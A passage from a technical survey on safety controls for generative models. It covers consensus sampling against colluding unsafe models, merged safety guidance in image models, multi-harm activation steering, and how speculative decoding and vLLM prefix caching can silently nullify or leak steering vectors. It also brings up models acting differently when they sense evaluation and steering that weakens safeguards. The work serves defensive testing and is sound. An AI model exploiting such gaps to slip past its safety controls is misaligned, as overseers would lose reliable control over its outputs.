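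Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random returns such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ returned none in 30 attempts, but with so few attempts the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. Abstentions fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

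*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated groups of models and found much more abstention, from 72% to 83%. It proposes a variant that returns one of the rejected responses instead of abstaining. The paper's main measure, the share of requests answered by a safe model, rose from 20% to 83%, and from 1% to 68% when the unsafe models colluded.

That measure counts an abstention as a failure. Subtracting abstentions and safe responses from the total shows that unsafe models answered about 8% of requests with consensus sampling and 17% with the variant, or 16% and 32% under collusion. The variant is more useful, but the original algorithm is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

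### Merged directions in image models

Members of an ensemble can dilute each other's effect, and so can safety directions within one model. Suppose a developer averages $m$ directions of length one, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm. The part of the average that points along direction 1 is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \cos\theta_{1j}\right)$$

where $\theta_{1j}$ is the angle between directions 1 and $j$. Seven perpendicular directions leave a seventh of each. Two directions that partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.5, leave a quarter. Stretching the average back to length one restores its strength but not its aim: with seven perpendicular directions, the share along each rises only to 0.38, and the rest of the push goes towards solving the other six problems.

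Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, measured how merging affects Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a safety method for image models. At each step, SLD runs an extra pass prompted with a list of harmful keywords and pushes the image away from the result. This extends classifier-free guidance and changes the model's predictions, not its activations. To cover several kinds of harm, SLD puts all the keywords into one list. The formula above is only an analogy for how the network processes a mixed list, because SLD doesn't average vectors.

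The team generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and varied the keywords. The table gives the percentage of images that automatic classifiers judged harmful.

| Keywords in the safety pass | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Matching category only | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Hate only | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity only | 64.6 | 18.6 |
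| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

On sexual prompts, the full list achieved only 29% of the reduction that the matching keywords did alone. On violent prompts it achieved 84%, probably because several other categories, such as self-harm and illegal activity, also push away from violence. A developer who tested the full list only on violent prompts would have missed most of the loss in effectiveness.

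Xiang and colleagues also conclude that guidance against one harm can amplify another, since the "hate" keywords raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%. The evidence for this is weaker, because a rise of five points on 500 prompts could be chance, and the rate stayed about the same on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model (51.0% and 50.2%). It is much clearer that mismatched keywords fail to help on sexual prompts. Merging also did less damage on the newer model, where the full list left 18.2% of images harmful and the matching keywords left 7.8%.

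To measure the conflict directly, the team computed a safety direction for each category at every sampling step and projected the merged direction onto it. They divided the signed length of this projection by the length of the merged direction and called the result a retention ratio. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It doesn't depend on the merged direction's length, so it can reveal a push in the wrong direction but not one that is too weak. On sexual prompts, the ratio for the sexual category was notably low, and the ratios fluctuated from step to step.

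### Choosing one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' proposed remedy is to use one category at a time. At each step, their method runs a separate pass for each category and subtracts the unprompted prediction to find how that category would change the image. It does the same for the user's prompt, then applies SLD with only the keywords of the category whose change is most similar to the prompt's.

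| Test set | No safety guidance | SLD, merged list | SLD, one category per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Image quality on harmless prompts hardly changed, but the extra passes raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. The largest gain, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, also depends on the wording of the list. Replacing the keywords with synonyms cut the share let through by the merged list alone from 25.2% to 14.8%, and choosing one category then lowered it by only another 4.2 points.

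Choosing a category once, before generation starts, was less reliable than choosing one at every step. When GPT-4o assigned each prompt to a category, the harmful rate was 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench, nearly as low as with stepwise choices, but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than with the merged list. Xiang and colleagues say this is because prompts can be ambiguous and a fixed choice can't change as the image develops.

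### Projection of the prompt's embedding

The team repeated the experiment with SAFREE, a method that works on the text embedding, the vectors that represent the prompt, before the image network receives them. If $P$ projects onto the subspace spanned by a set of harmful concepts, SAFREE changes the embedding $e$ to

$$e' = (I - P)\,e$$

This is the ablation formula with several directions removed at once, whereas SLD adds a push, much as steering does. Projection acts only on the prompt, so it can't respond to harmful content that develops later, as the image is generated.

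On sexual prompts, SAFREE left 32.6% of images harmful with only the matching category, 41.0% with "hate" added and 63.0% with all seven categories, compared with 67.2% for no safeguard. Cancellation between directions doesn't explain this, because SAFREE removes directions instead of adding pushes that can oppose each other. In theory, merging should do less damage here, since removing more directions can only remove more of the embedding, provided the merged subspace contains all the separate ones. The merged keywords may not produce such a subspace, or they may disturb the check that decides whether a prompt is harmful enough to alter.

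Selecting the category that accounts for most of the embedding reduced the harmful rate from 41.5% to 37.5% on T2VSafetyBench and from 24.2% to 17.5% on Unsafe Diffusion. These reductions were smaller than those for SLD. The selection took almost no extra time because it needs no further passes through the image network.

### Several harms in one language-model prompt

Steering for only one harm category can miss the second harm when a request involves two. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that answered a request involving both self-harm and violence with crisis support, but then supplied dangerous details. Their method, CAM-Steer, keeps a separate steering direction for each of seven harms. It estimates the risk of each harm from how close the model's activation is to those of typical unsafe and safe examples, weights the directions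 by these risks, and turns the activation towards the weighted mix without changing its length.

The table compares three ways of combining the directions, by the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely.

| Model | Weighted by risk | Equal weights | Highest risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5 | 96.2 | 97.3 |

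The weighted mix performed best on all three models, although on Gemma it beat the single highest-risk direction by about three requests out of 1,400. Equal weights also did far better than the merged list did on sexual prompts in SLD. Measured against unsteered Llama, which handled 72.4% of the requests safely, equal weighting kept 87% of the full method's improvement. One reason may be that CAM-Steer rescales the mixed direction to length one, so averaging can make the direction less accurate without weakening the steering.

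CAM-Steer did better than other steering methods on prompts that combined two to five harms. Unsteered Qwen3-8B handled 83.3% of these prompts safely. CAM-Steer raised this to 88.9%, while contrastive activation addition lowered it to 81.7% and K-Steering, which uses a classifier to guide several attributes at once, lowered it to 78.2%. K-Steering had improved Llama's average on the ordinary requests by 5.3 points, but that gain didn't carry over to Qwen on prompts with several harms.

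## Speculative decoding and cached prompts

Speculative decoding and prompt caching both make language models faster, and both are supposed to leave the output unchanged. In speculative decoding, it has been proved that steering has its full effect on the output when applied to the large model that checks the tokens, and no effect when applied to the small model that drafts them. Prompt caching reuses earlier computation whenever the text is the same, even if the steering has changed since. This follows from how serving software identifies cached text, but nobody seems to have measured the effect with a safety vector.

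### Drafting and checking

A language model normally needs one run for every token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, reduced the number of runs by letting a small drafter guess several tokens ahead. Write $q(y)$ for the drafter's probability of token $y$ and $p(y)$ for the main model's, both after any temperature or filter. Each round works like this:

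1. The drafter writes a few tokens, one after another.
2. The main model processes all of them in a single run, which gives its own probabilities at every drafted position.
3. From left to right, the procedure accepts each drafted token with probability $\min(1,\, p(y)/q(y))$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from

$$r(y) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(y)-q(y))}{\sum_{y'} \max(0,\; p(y')-q(y'))}$$

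5. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the main model's probabilities.

The output follows the main model exactly. The procedure drafts and accepts token $y$ with probability $\min(p(y), q(y))$, and replacements supply the missing $p(y) - \min(p(y), q(y))$, so the total is $p(y)$ whatever the drafter predicts. The drafter affects only the speed, through the share of drafted tokens that survive the check:

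$$\sum_y \min(p(y), q(y))$$

Leviathan and colleagues used speculative decoding to make an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarisation model two to three times faster. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed the method independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. They note that its output distribution matches the original model's "within hardware numerics", that is, up to rounding errors.

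### Steering one model or both

Suppose the next token begins either a refusal or an answer, and both the main model and the drafter refuse 20% of the time. A steering vector then raises the main model's refusal rate to 90%, while the drafter's stays at 20%. The procedure accepts every drafted refusal, because the main model's probability of refusal ($p$) is higher than the drafter's ($q$). It accepts a drafted answer with probability $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$. It therefore accepts $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 30\%$ of drafts. It replaces the other 70% with refusals, since only refusal has $p$ greater than $q$, so the user sees a refusal $20\% + 70\% = 90\%$ of the time.

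If we steer only the drafter, raising its refusal rate to 90% while the target model's stays at 20%, the procedure accepts a drafted refusal with probability $0.2/0.9$ and replaces every rejected refusal with an answer. The final refusal rate is therefore still 20%.

| Steered model | Main model refuses | Drafter refuses | Output refuses | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
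| Main model only | 90% | 20% | 90% | 30% |
| Drafter only | 20% | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Speculative decoding multiplies the effect of steering by one in the main model and by zero in the drafter. A stronger vector in the drafter can't help, because the main model's check of the drafted tokens removes the vector's effect at any strength.

A lower acceptance rate shows that the two models disagree, but it is 30% in both mismatched cases, so it can't show which model is steered. The drop may also be brief, because once the text begins with "Sorry", an unsteered drafter will probably continue the refusal much as the main model would.

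Steering the drafter alone can improve its guesses. In *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding*, Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer (2026) computed a vector from the main model's activations after each check and fed it into the layers of a fine-tuned drafter. With Vicuna 13B and a 160-million-parameter drafter, the average number of tokens per check rose from 1.88 to 2.96. With Llama 3.1 8B and a drafter that already matched it well, the average rose only from 4.91 to 5.00. They measured only efficiency, since the check preserves the main model's distribution. Because this kind of drafter receives the main model's activations, it might partly follow a safety vector in the main model, but they trained it only with an unsteered main model.

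The guarantee applies to the probabilities the main model produces during the check, so the steering vector must be applied at every drafted position during that check. Ordinary generation adds one token per run, so a simple steering script may change only the last position in the input. During a check, that position determines only the extra token in step 5. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, the procedure reaches that step in about a third of rounds, and nearly all the other tokens would come from unsteered predictions. This is a deduction from the algorithm, not a reported fault.

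### Looser acceptance rules

Some developers may accept small changes to the output for more speed. Leviathan and colleagues describe a version that multiplies $q(y)$ by a lenience factor $l$ before the comparison, so that more drafted tokens are accepted. No token can then become more than $1/l$ times as likely as under the main model. The next table shows the effect of this rule with the steered main model at 90% and the unsteered drafter at 20%. The speedups are those they report for translation without steering.

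| Lenience $l$ | Output refuses | Drafts accepted | Speed-up in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 90% | 30% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 3.1 times |
| 0.3 | 67% | 53% | 3.6 times |
| 0.1 | 20% | 100% | 5 times |

At $l = 0.1$, the procedure accepts every draft and the steering has no effect on this token. The limit of $1/l$ preserves more of the steering effect when the behaviour is rare. If steering cuts an unwanted token to 0.1% and the drafter still gives it 20%, the token appears 1% of the time at the same setting, which is ten times the steered rate but far below the drafter's. Lenience also lets a steered drafter influence the text. When only the drafter is steered, refusals rise from 20% to 40% at $l = 0.5$.

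### What a prompt cache stores

The keys and values that attention layers compute for earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so a language model keeps them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. It first fills the cache for the whole prompt in a stage called prefill, then adds one entry per generated token.

Prefix caching extends this reuse across requests. If two requests start with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the second can reuse the keys and values stored for that text. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, stores them in blocks. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program computes each block's identifier from the tokens in the block, all the tokens before it, and any "extra hashes" needed to tell blocks apart.

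According to the same page, caching "won't change model outputs". That is true if identical tokens always produce identical keys and values. A LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, breaks this condition, so vLLM includes the adapter's ID in the identifier. A steering vector breaks it too, but the page doesn't include steering in its examples of extra hashes, which are adapter IDs, image hashes and "cache salts" that keep customers' caches separate.

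### When the steering changes but the text doesn't

Consider a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, a question of 40 tokens and blocks of 16. vLLM caches only full blocks, so a later request with the same system prompt but a different question can reuse 62 blocks, or 992 tokens. Unless something else separates the two requests, the later one gets this mixture:

| Earlier request | Later request | 992 reused tokens | Last 48 prompt tokens and the answer |
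|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Steered | Unsteered | Steered |
| Steered | Unsteered | Steered | Unsteered |
| Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |

In the first row, the request loses the part of the intervention meant for the system prompt. In the second, a user who should get the ordinary model gets one that attends to 992 steered tokens. If the vector enters after layer 14, the stored keys and values differ from the unsteered ones only in the layers above 14, but every generated token attends to them in those layers. The table is an inference from how vLLM identifies blocks.

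When a steered request reuses an unsteered prompt cache, how much of the steering it loses depends on where the method adds the vector. Contrastive activation addition adds it only after the user's prompt, so it loses nothing. A method that steers every token still steers the answer, but not the reused tokens. If a method adds the vector at only one prompt position and that position is in a reused block, the model doesn't recompute it, so the intervention has no effect and no error appears.

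vLLM also caches blocks that fill up during generation, so in a long conversation a steered answer can become part of the stored prefix for the next turn. If steering is then turned off, the earlier answer's cached keys and values still reflect it.

Caching could also interfere with decoders that contrast two passes over the same text. In Su and colleagues' method, one pass adds a steering vector and the other subtracts it. If a developer ran the passes as separate vLLM requests, the second could reuse prompt blocks cached from the first, and those blocks would carry the first pass's steering instead of the second's.

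These faults would vary with traffic. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks when it runs out of space, so the same request might be fully steered when no one has recently used its system prompt, but only partly steered just after someone has. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a user on vLLM's forum described a similar problem without steering. One request fell into endless repetition, and then others with the same system prompt did too. Changing the prompt slightly stopped the repetition. The user suspected the prefix cache, but the report doesn't establish the cause.

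### Editing the cache on purpose

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, turned this persistence into a method. They wanted small models to reason step by step. They collected keys and values from prompts whose examples included reasoning and from prompts whose examples gave only answers, and averaged the differences $S^k$ and $S^v$. After prefill, they changed the stored entries for one token at the end of the prompt, once, in every layer:

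$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

Generation then proceeds without further intervention. (A vector added to every key would cancel in the attention weights, as in the video model described earlier, but this one shifts a single token's key.)

With greedy decoding, cache steering improved accuracy in 20 of 24 combinations of six models and four reasoning tests, and beat activation steering in 19. The results below are for GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

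| Model and test | Unsteered | "Let's think step by step" | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 74.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 18.0 |

Cache steering did about as well as the simple written instruction, beating it in 13 of the 24 cases. Under random sampling its gains were less consistent, and it beat the unsteered model in only 14 cases. Steering changed behaviour more clearly than accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 156 to 297 tokens on average, compared with 175 when the prompt asked for reasoning. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6% on a subset of competition mathematics problems.

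Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering, while activation steering took about 15. Because cache steering edits the cache only once, it also avoids a build-up of the steering effect that Belitsky and colleagues describe in activation steering, where each steered token affects later tokens, which are then steered again.

Their results make accidental carry-over more plausible, because editing a single token's stored entries nearly doubled the length of an answer. But they chose that edit to be effective, and it worked best at about six times the measured difference in values. Ordinary steering may leave a weaker effect on each token's entries, but it could affect hundreds of tokens.

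If the server stores a deliberately edited block under the original tokens, the edit would also leak into another request with the same complete prompt. vLLM users would currently have to modify the program to try this, because vLLM has no public interface for changing cached blocks, according to a reply in the forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*

### Steering in serving software

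vLLM doesn't let users change a model's activations either, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in from IBM adds this ability, as do two others: EasySteer, which Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) present in *EasySteer*, and *vLLM-Lens*, which the UK government publishes.

Batching is the best-documented part of these systems. vLLM processes tokens from many requests in one run, so a vector added to a layer's entire output would affect every request in the batch. vLLM-Lens looks up which tokens belong to which request and steers only the tokens of the intended requests. vLLM Hook lets users set the vector, layers and strength for each request. EasySteer can also limit steering to certain tokens, positions or stages of processing. EasySteer produced 8,991 tokens per second on short outputs when steering all 28 layers of a small model, 12% fewer than plain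 vLLM. That test used vectors of zeros to keep the outputs equally long, so it measured how much steering slows generation but not how it changes the outputs.

Ko and colleagues also warn that custom steering code built on ordinary PyTorch hooks, which are functions that run whenever a layer does, works only in vLLM's eager mode. vLLM normally saves time by replaying recorded sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, and their plug-in builds the steering into those recordings.

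There is much less information about caching and drafting. Ko and colleagues do not explain what happens to a steered request when prefix caching or speculative decoding is on, and neither does Alan Cooney in the documentation of *vLLM-lens*. Caching could cause errors in Cooney's example, which inserts an activation at one position of a prompt so that an "activation oracle", a model trained to interpret activations, can describe it in words. If vLLM reused the cached block containing that position, someone who asked the same question about a second activation could get an answer about the first. The plug-in may prevent this, but the documentation does not confirm it.

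vLLM's developers write that patching vLLM to extract activations has typically meant disabling prefix caching. SourcePulse's *EasySteer by ZJU-REAL*, a third-party summary, lists the same limitation for EasySteer's extraction feature. *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)*, a February 2026 vLLM proposal for its sister project vLLM-Omni, calls caching "effectively unavailable" for requests that take in or return activations. These limits concern reading activations or passing them between requests, so they don't show that steering disables the cache.

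Operators can't rely on the default settings to prevent these features from running together. Prefix caching is on by default in both standard vLLM and the version for Amazon's chips, as AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* explains. In recent versions, it can run alongside speculative decoding with a suitable configuration, according to a reply in *Can speculative decoding and prefix caching take effect simultaneously?*. Aleph Alpha's *Enable user-defined steering for a checkpoint*, the manual for a commercial product with steering, states that changing the steering strength requires a restart, which would presumably also empty the cache.

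The simplest protection is to turn prefix caching off, but then every prompt must be processed in full. vLLM's cache salt requires less computation. It is a value that can be sent with a request, and vLLM mixes it into the identifier of the first block. Each later identifier builds on the one before, so requests with different salts share no blocks. vLLM introduced salts to stop attackers from inferring other people's prompts from response times, but a developer could also derive the salt from the steering vector, its layers and its strength. vLLM would then cache the system prompt separately for steered and unsteered requests. If the strength changed mid-conversation, the new salt would make vLLM process the earlier turns again under the new setting.

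## Testing a control inside the procedure that users meet

Researchers usually test steering on a single pass, without random sampling, a reranker, a vote or a shared cache. This can show that a vector works on the model, but its effect on the outputs users get may still be different. A better test is to compare outputs with and without the intervention inside the exact sampling procedure that users will meet, then switch off parts of that procedure to see which ones matter.

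### Greedy text and forced choices

Recent studies mostly score steering on forced-choice tests or on longer answers generated with greedy decoding. In a forced-choice test, the model picks between lettered answers, and researchers compare the probabilities of the letters or read a single token. Greedy decoding always produces the same text for a given prompt.

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) explain this choice in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*. They steered multilingual models towards knowledge of particular regions, such as which sports people there like to watch. They argue that random sampling adds variation that can make it unclear whether the vector or chance changed a score. That is a good reason when effects are small, and their largest gain for any one region was 1.5 percentage points.

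| Study | Choice questions | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| *SteeringSafety* | Mostly one generated token, temperature 0 | Up to 64 tokens, temperature 0 |
| Al Ghussin and colleagues | Probabilities of four letters | Greedy, up to 32 tokens |
| Raj | Probabilities of two answers | Greedy, up to 2,056 tokens |

Greedy decoding shows only which token is most likely. Suppose a vector lowers the probability of an unwanted answer from 60% to 40%, and there is only one alternative. Under greedy decoding, the rate of the unwanted answer falls from 100% to zero. With random sampling, at least one of 16 candidates still contains the unwanted answer 99.97% of the time, and a reranker that scores that answer highest will select it. A test with one fixed random seed has a similar weakness, because it shows only one of the many answers a user could receive.

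### What the safety studies found

The team behind *SteeringSafety* tested five steering methods on three main models with 17 datasets. They steered one behaviour at a time, such as hallucination or bias, and measured the side effects on the $m$ datasets that they weren't trying to change. With $y_j$ as the score on dataset $j$, their measure of side effects is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j^{\text{steered}} - y_j\right)^2}$$

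Squaring the changes stops gains on one dataset from cancelling out losses on another. No method worked best for every model and behaviour. Side effects were largest for social behaviours such as sycophancy and for moral and political judgements, while average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases usually reduced the side effects, except for bias.

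Some failures were visible only in the generated text. On questions about political opinions, steered Llama-3.1-8B gave no valid answer in 66.7% of cases and Gemma-2-2B gave none in 35.1%. The team therefore scored these questions by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. This is a fair way to measure which opinion a model leans towards, but a product that needs the model to write an answer letter wouldn't get one in those cases. If voting code dropped the invalid responses, it would count only a third of Llama's samples.

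The standard set-up also rejected any vector that changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in logits. A decoder that multiplies the change in logits by a net 1.5 would therefore raise the divergence from 0.1 to about 0.23, so a vector that passes the check on a single forward pass can fail it inside the decoder.

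Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested more closely whether steering changes behaviour it should leave alone. They applied five methods to four models of up to 8 billion parameters and averaged the results over three runs. They measured general abilities and behaviour closely related to the target, then measured the related behaviour again under misleading or adversarial prompts. Steering mostly preserved general abilities and related behaviour on ordinary prompts, but under adversarial prompts, steering with a benign purpose could weaken a model's safeguards. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, report a similar risk for vectors made from one narrow task.

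### When a vector follows the letter

A forced-choice test can also misidentify what a vector controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They made vectors by contrastive activation addition from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that encodes the meaning "expected" should now favour whichever letter has that meaning, while one that encodes only the letter would still favour C.

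The table shows how far the vectors pushed four models towards the original letter and towards the original meaning, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. The values are differences in log-probability.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Push towards the letter | Push towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
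| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, a vector that pushes the model towards an answer's letter would get the same score as one that pushes it towards the answer's meaning, so the usual test can't tell them apart. Collecting the activations before the model had read the answer options, instead of just before its answer, removed 98% of the push towards the letter. However, vectors followed meaning more than letters on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, and in one of the four models they also did so in a fuller version of the NormBank test.

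Some voting systems shuffle the answer options between samples to avoid a bias towards one letter. A steering vector that favours the letter C would then favour each answer equally often, so its effect on the vote would average out.

Forced choices also predicted free text poorly. Gao and colleagues tested the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models, with three language models as judges. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between letters but didn't increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector raised sycophancy in free text but not in the letter test, where Panickssery and colleagues had also found no increase at the same strength.

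Raj found a similar gap on newer models after fixing each vector's layer and strength in advance. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against refusal lowered the refusal score of free-text answers from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. Steering moved sycophancy in the intended direction both ways, from 2.29 down to 1.35 and up to 2.77. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. A one-token test would not reveal such answers, and a product with a length limit would cut them off.

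### What is known about real products

Little is public about steering as a safety control in products, although Aleph Alpha's commercial system includes steering. Developers also use steering to test models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then checked whether its behaviour got worse.

It isn't publicly clear which consumer products, if any, rely on a steering vector for safety, or what sampling procedure they use with it. We can't learn this from the published tests. Raj warns that passing a set of benchmarks doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, which would require tests on the kind of input the intervention will receive in use. *SteeringSafety* also leaves open whether its findings hold for agents.

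### Crossing the intervention with the procedure

The most useful basic test has four conditions, with the vector on or off and the sampling procedure on or off. The earlier example of silent cancellation, in which a decoder subtracted pass B from pass A, gives these refusal rates:

| | Vector off | Vector on | Effect of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A alone | 12% | 88% | +76 points |
| Full decoder | 18% | 20% | +2 points |

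Write $y_{11}$ for the rate with both on, $y_{10}$ for the vector alone, $y_{01}$ for the procedure alone and $y_{00}$ for neither. The procedure changes the vector's effect by

$$(y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

Here the difference is $2 - 76 = -74$ points. Comparing only the two steered conditions would give −68 points, because that comparison leaves out the small rise in refusals that the decoder causes without steering.

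A vector's effect can shrink by many percentage points when a decoder is added simply because the decoder has already removed nearly all harmful answers, leaving the vector little to remove. This may have happened in the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues. Comparing the vector's effect on the logits as well as on behaviour separates this case from one in which the decoder cancels the vector's effect.

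Most products combine several procedures, and each needs a defined "off" setting. This is a scale of 1 for image guidance; a contrast weight of zero for contrastive decoding; a single sample for reranking or voting; the main model alone for speculative decoding; and an empty cache for prompt caching. Testing three such procedures in every on/off combination, with and without the vector, takes 16 conditions. A developer could first measure the vector's effect with all the procedures on and with all of them off, then test them separately if the effect differs. This shortcut can miss two faults that offset each other, such as guidance that amplifies the vector and a reused cache that removes some of it. Changing either setting later would then expose the other fault.

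Every condition should use the same prompts, including the product's real system prompt and some adversarial requests. The developer should fix the vector's layer and strength beforehand, because tuning them on the test prompts would make the control look better than it is. The developer can test the cache by sending an unsteered request immediately before a steered one with the same system prompt, because activations left over from the first request could affect the second.

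### Random vectors as a control

Any large disturbance to the activations can change the output, so each steered condition needs a comparison with random vectors of equal length. Raj made this comparison for 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, and the random vectors raised it by 0.001.

Vectors of equal length can disrupt a network by different amounts, because the network responds more strongly in some directions than in others. Raj therefore also adjusted random vectors until they changed answers to unrelated questions as much as the real vector did. Raj made another set of vectors from the same example pairs as the real one, but with the "positive" and "negative" labels swapped at random. Neither kind had much effect on the target behaviour.

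One random vector isn't enough as a control, because it may happen to help or harm. Al Ghussin and colleagues averaged over four, Gao and colleagues over five, and Raj used 20 of each kind. The controls also have to run inside the full procedure, because guidance or reranking may amplify general damage. Guidance could have amplified the damage from the random vectors in the experiments by Meral and colleagues. If random and real vectors change the final output equally, the developer has found general damage rather than control over the output.

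### Locating the loss

Measuring at several stages can show where the vector's effect disappears, if it does. The simplest version records the activations, the combined prediction and the final output. When the procedure uses several passes, each pass's prediction is also worth recording.

| Activations | Prediction of each pass | Combined prediction | Final output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
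| No shift | No shift | No shift | No change | The vector didn't run, or the server reused a stored computation |
| Shift | No shift | No shift | No change | Later layers undo the shift, or the direction is ineffective |
| Shift | Shift | No shift | No change | The passes cancel |
| Shift | Shift | Shift | No change | Token choice, reranking, voting, answer extraction or self-correction |

These comparisons need identical input. Once the steered and unsteered answers differ by a word, that difference alone changes the later logits. The developer can avoid this by feeding the model the same fixed text with the vector on and off and recording the predictions at each position. The gap between the logits of wanted and unwanted tokens is the right measure to compare for language models.

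In speculative decoding, the developer has to take these measurements in the main model while it checks the draft. With prompt caching, the stored keys and values for the system prompt also count as activations. If the developer measures only newly computed tokens, the shift could look normal even though several hundred reused tokens have no shift at all.

The operator has to repeat the test after any change that could alter the net multiplier or which candidate is selected, such as a new guidance scale, a different number of candidates or an update to the serving software. This includes a reranker update, even if the model and vector stay the same. After release, the operator can regularly send a fixed set of test prompts through the live service, with and without the vector. This also catches faults that depend on other users' traffic.

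### How many samples

Detecting a large loss takes few samples. With $N$ independent answers in each of the four basic conditions, the standard error of the change in the vector's effect is at most $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 400 answers per condition (1,600 in total), the 95% margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect the 74-point loss in the example.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more. Suppose a product picks the best of 64 candidates, and the developer wants the user to receive an unwanted answer less than 1% of the time even if the reranker always prefers it. By the best-of-n formula, the rate $p$ for a single sample must satisfy

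$$1-(1-p)^{64} < 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.000157$$

That is about one failure in 6,400 samples. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough samples without a failure that a model exactly at the limit would get through them all only 5% of the time:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.000157)} \approx 19{,}000$$

| Candidates per request | Highest allowed rate per sample | Samples needed without a failure |
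|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 16 | 0.063% | About 4,800 |
| 64 | 0.016% | About 19,000 |

A typical safety benchmark is much smaller. The *SteeringSafety* test set for harmful requests has 858 prompts. With 64 candidates, the same calculation could rule out only worst-case failure rates above 20%, even if a control passed on all 858 random samples.

The 19,000 samples make about 299 sets of 64. The developer could instead run the real reranker on 299 sets and check only the returned answers, which takes the same amount of generation but much less checking. If none fails, the failure rate with that reranker is below 1% with 95% confidence. Checking all 19,000 samples gives a stronger result because it holds for any reranker the developer later switches to, as long as the vector and sampling settings stay the same.

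A good control can easily fail a test that allows no failures in 19,000 samples. If its true failure rate is half the allowed limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to tolerate one failure should decide this in advance and draw about 30,000 samples.

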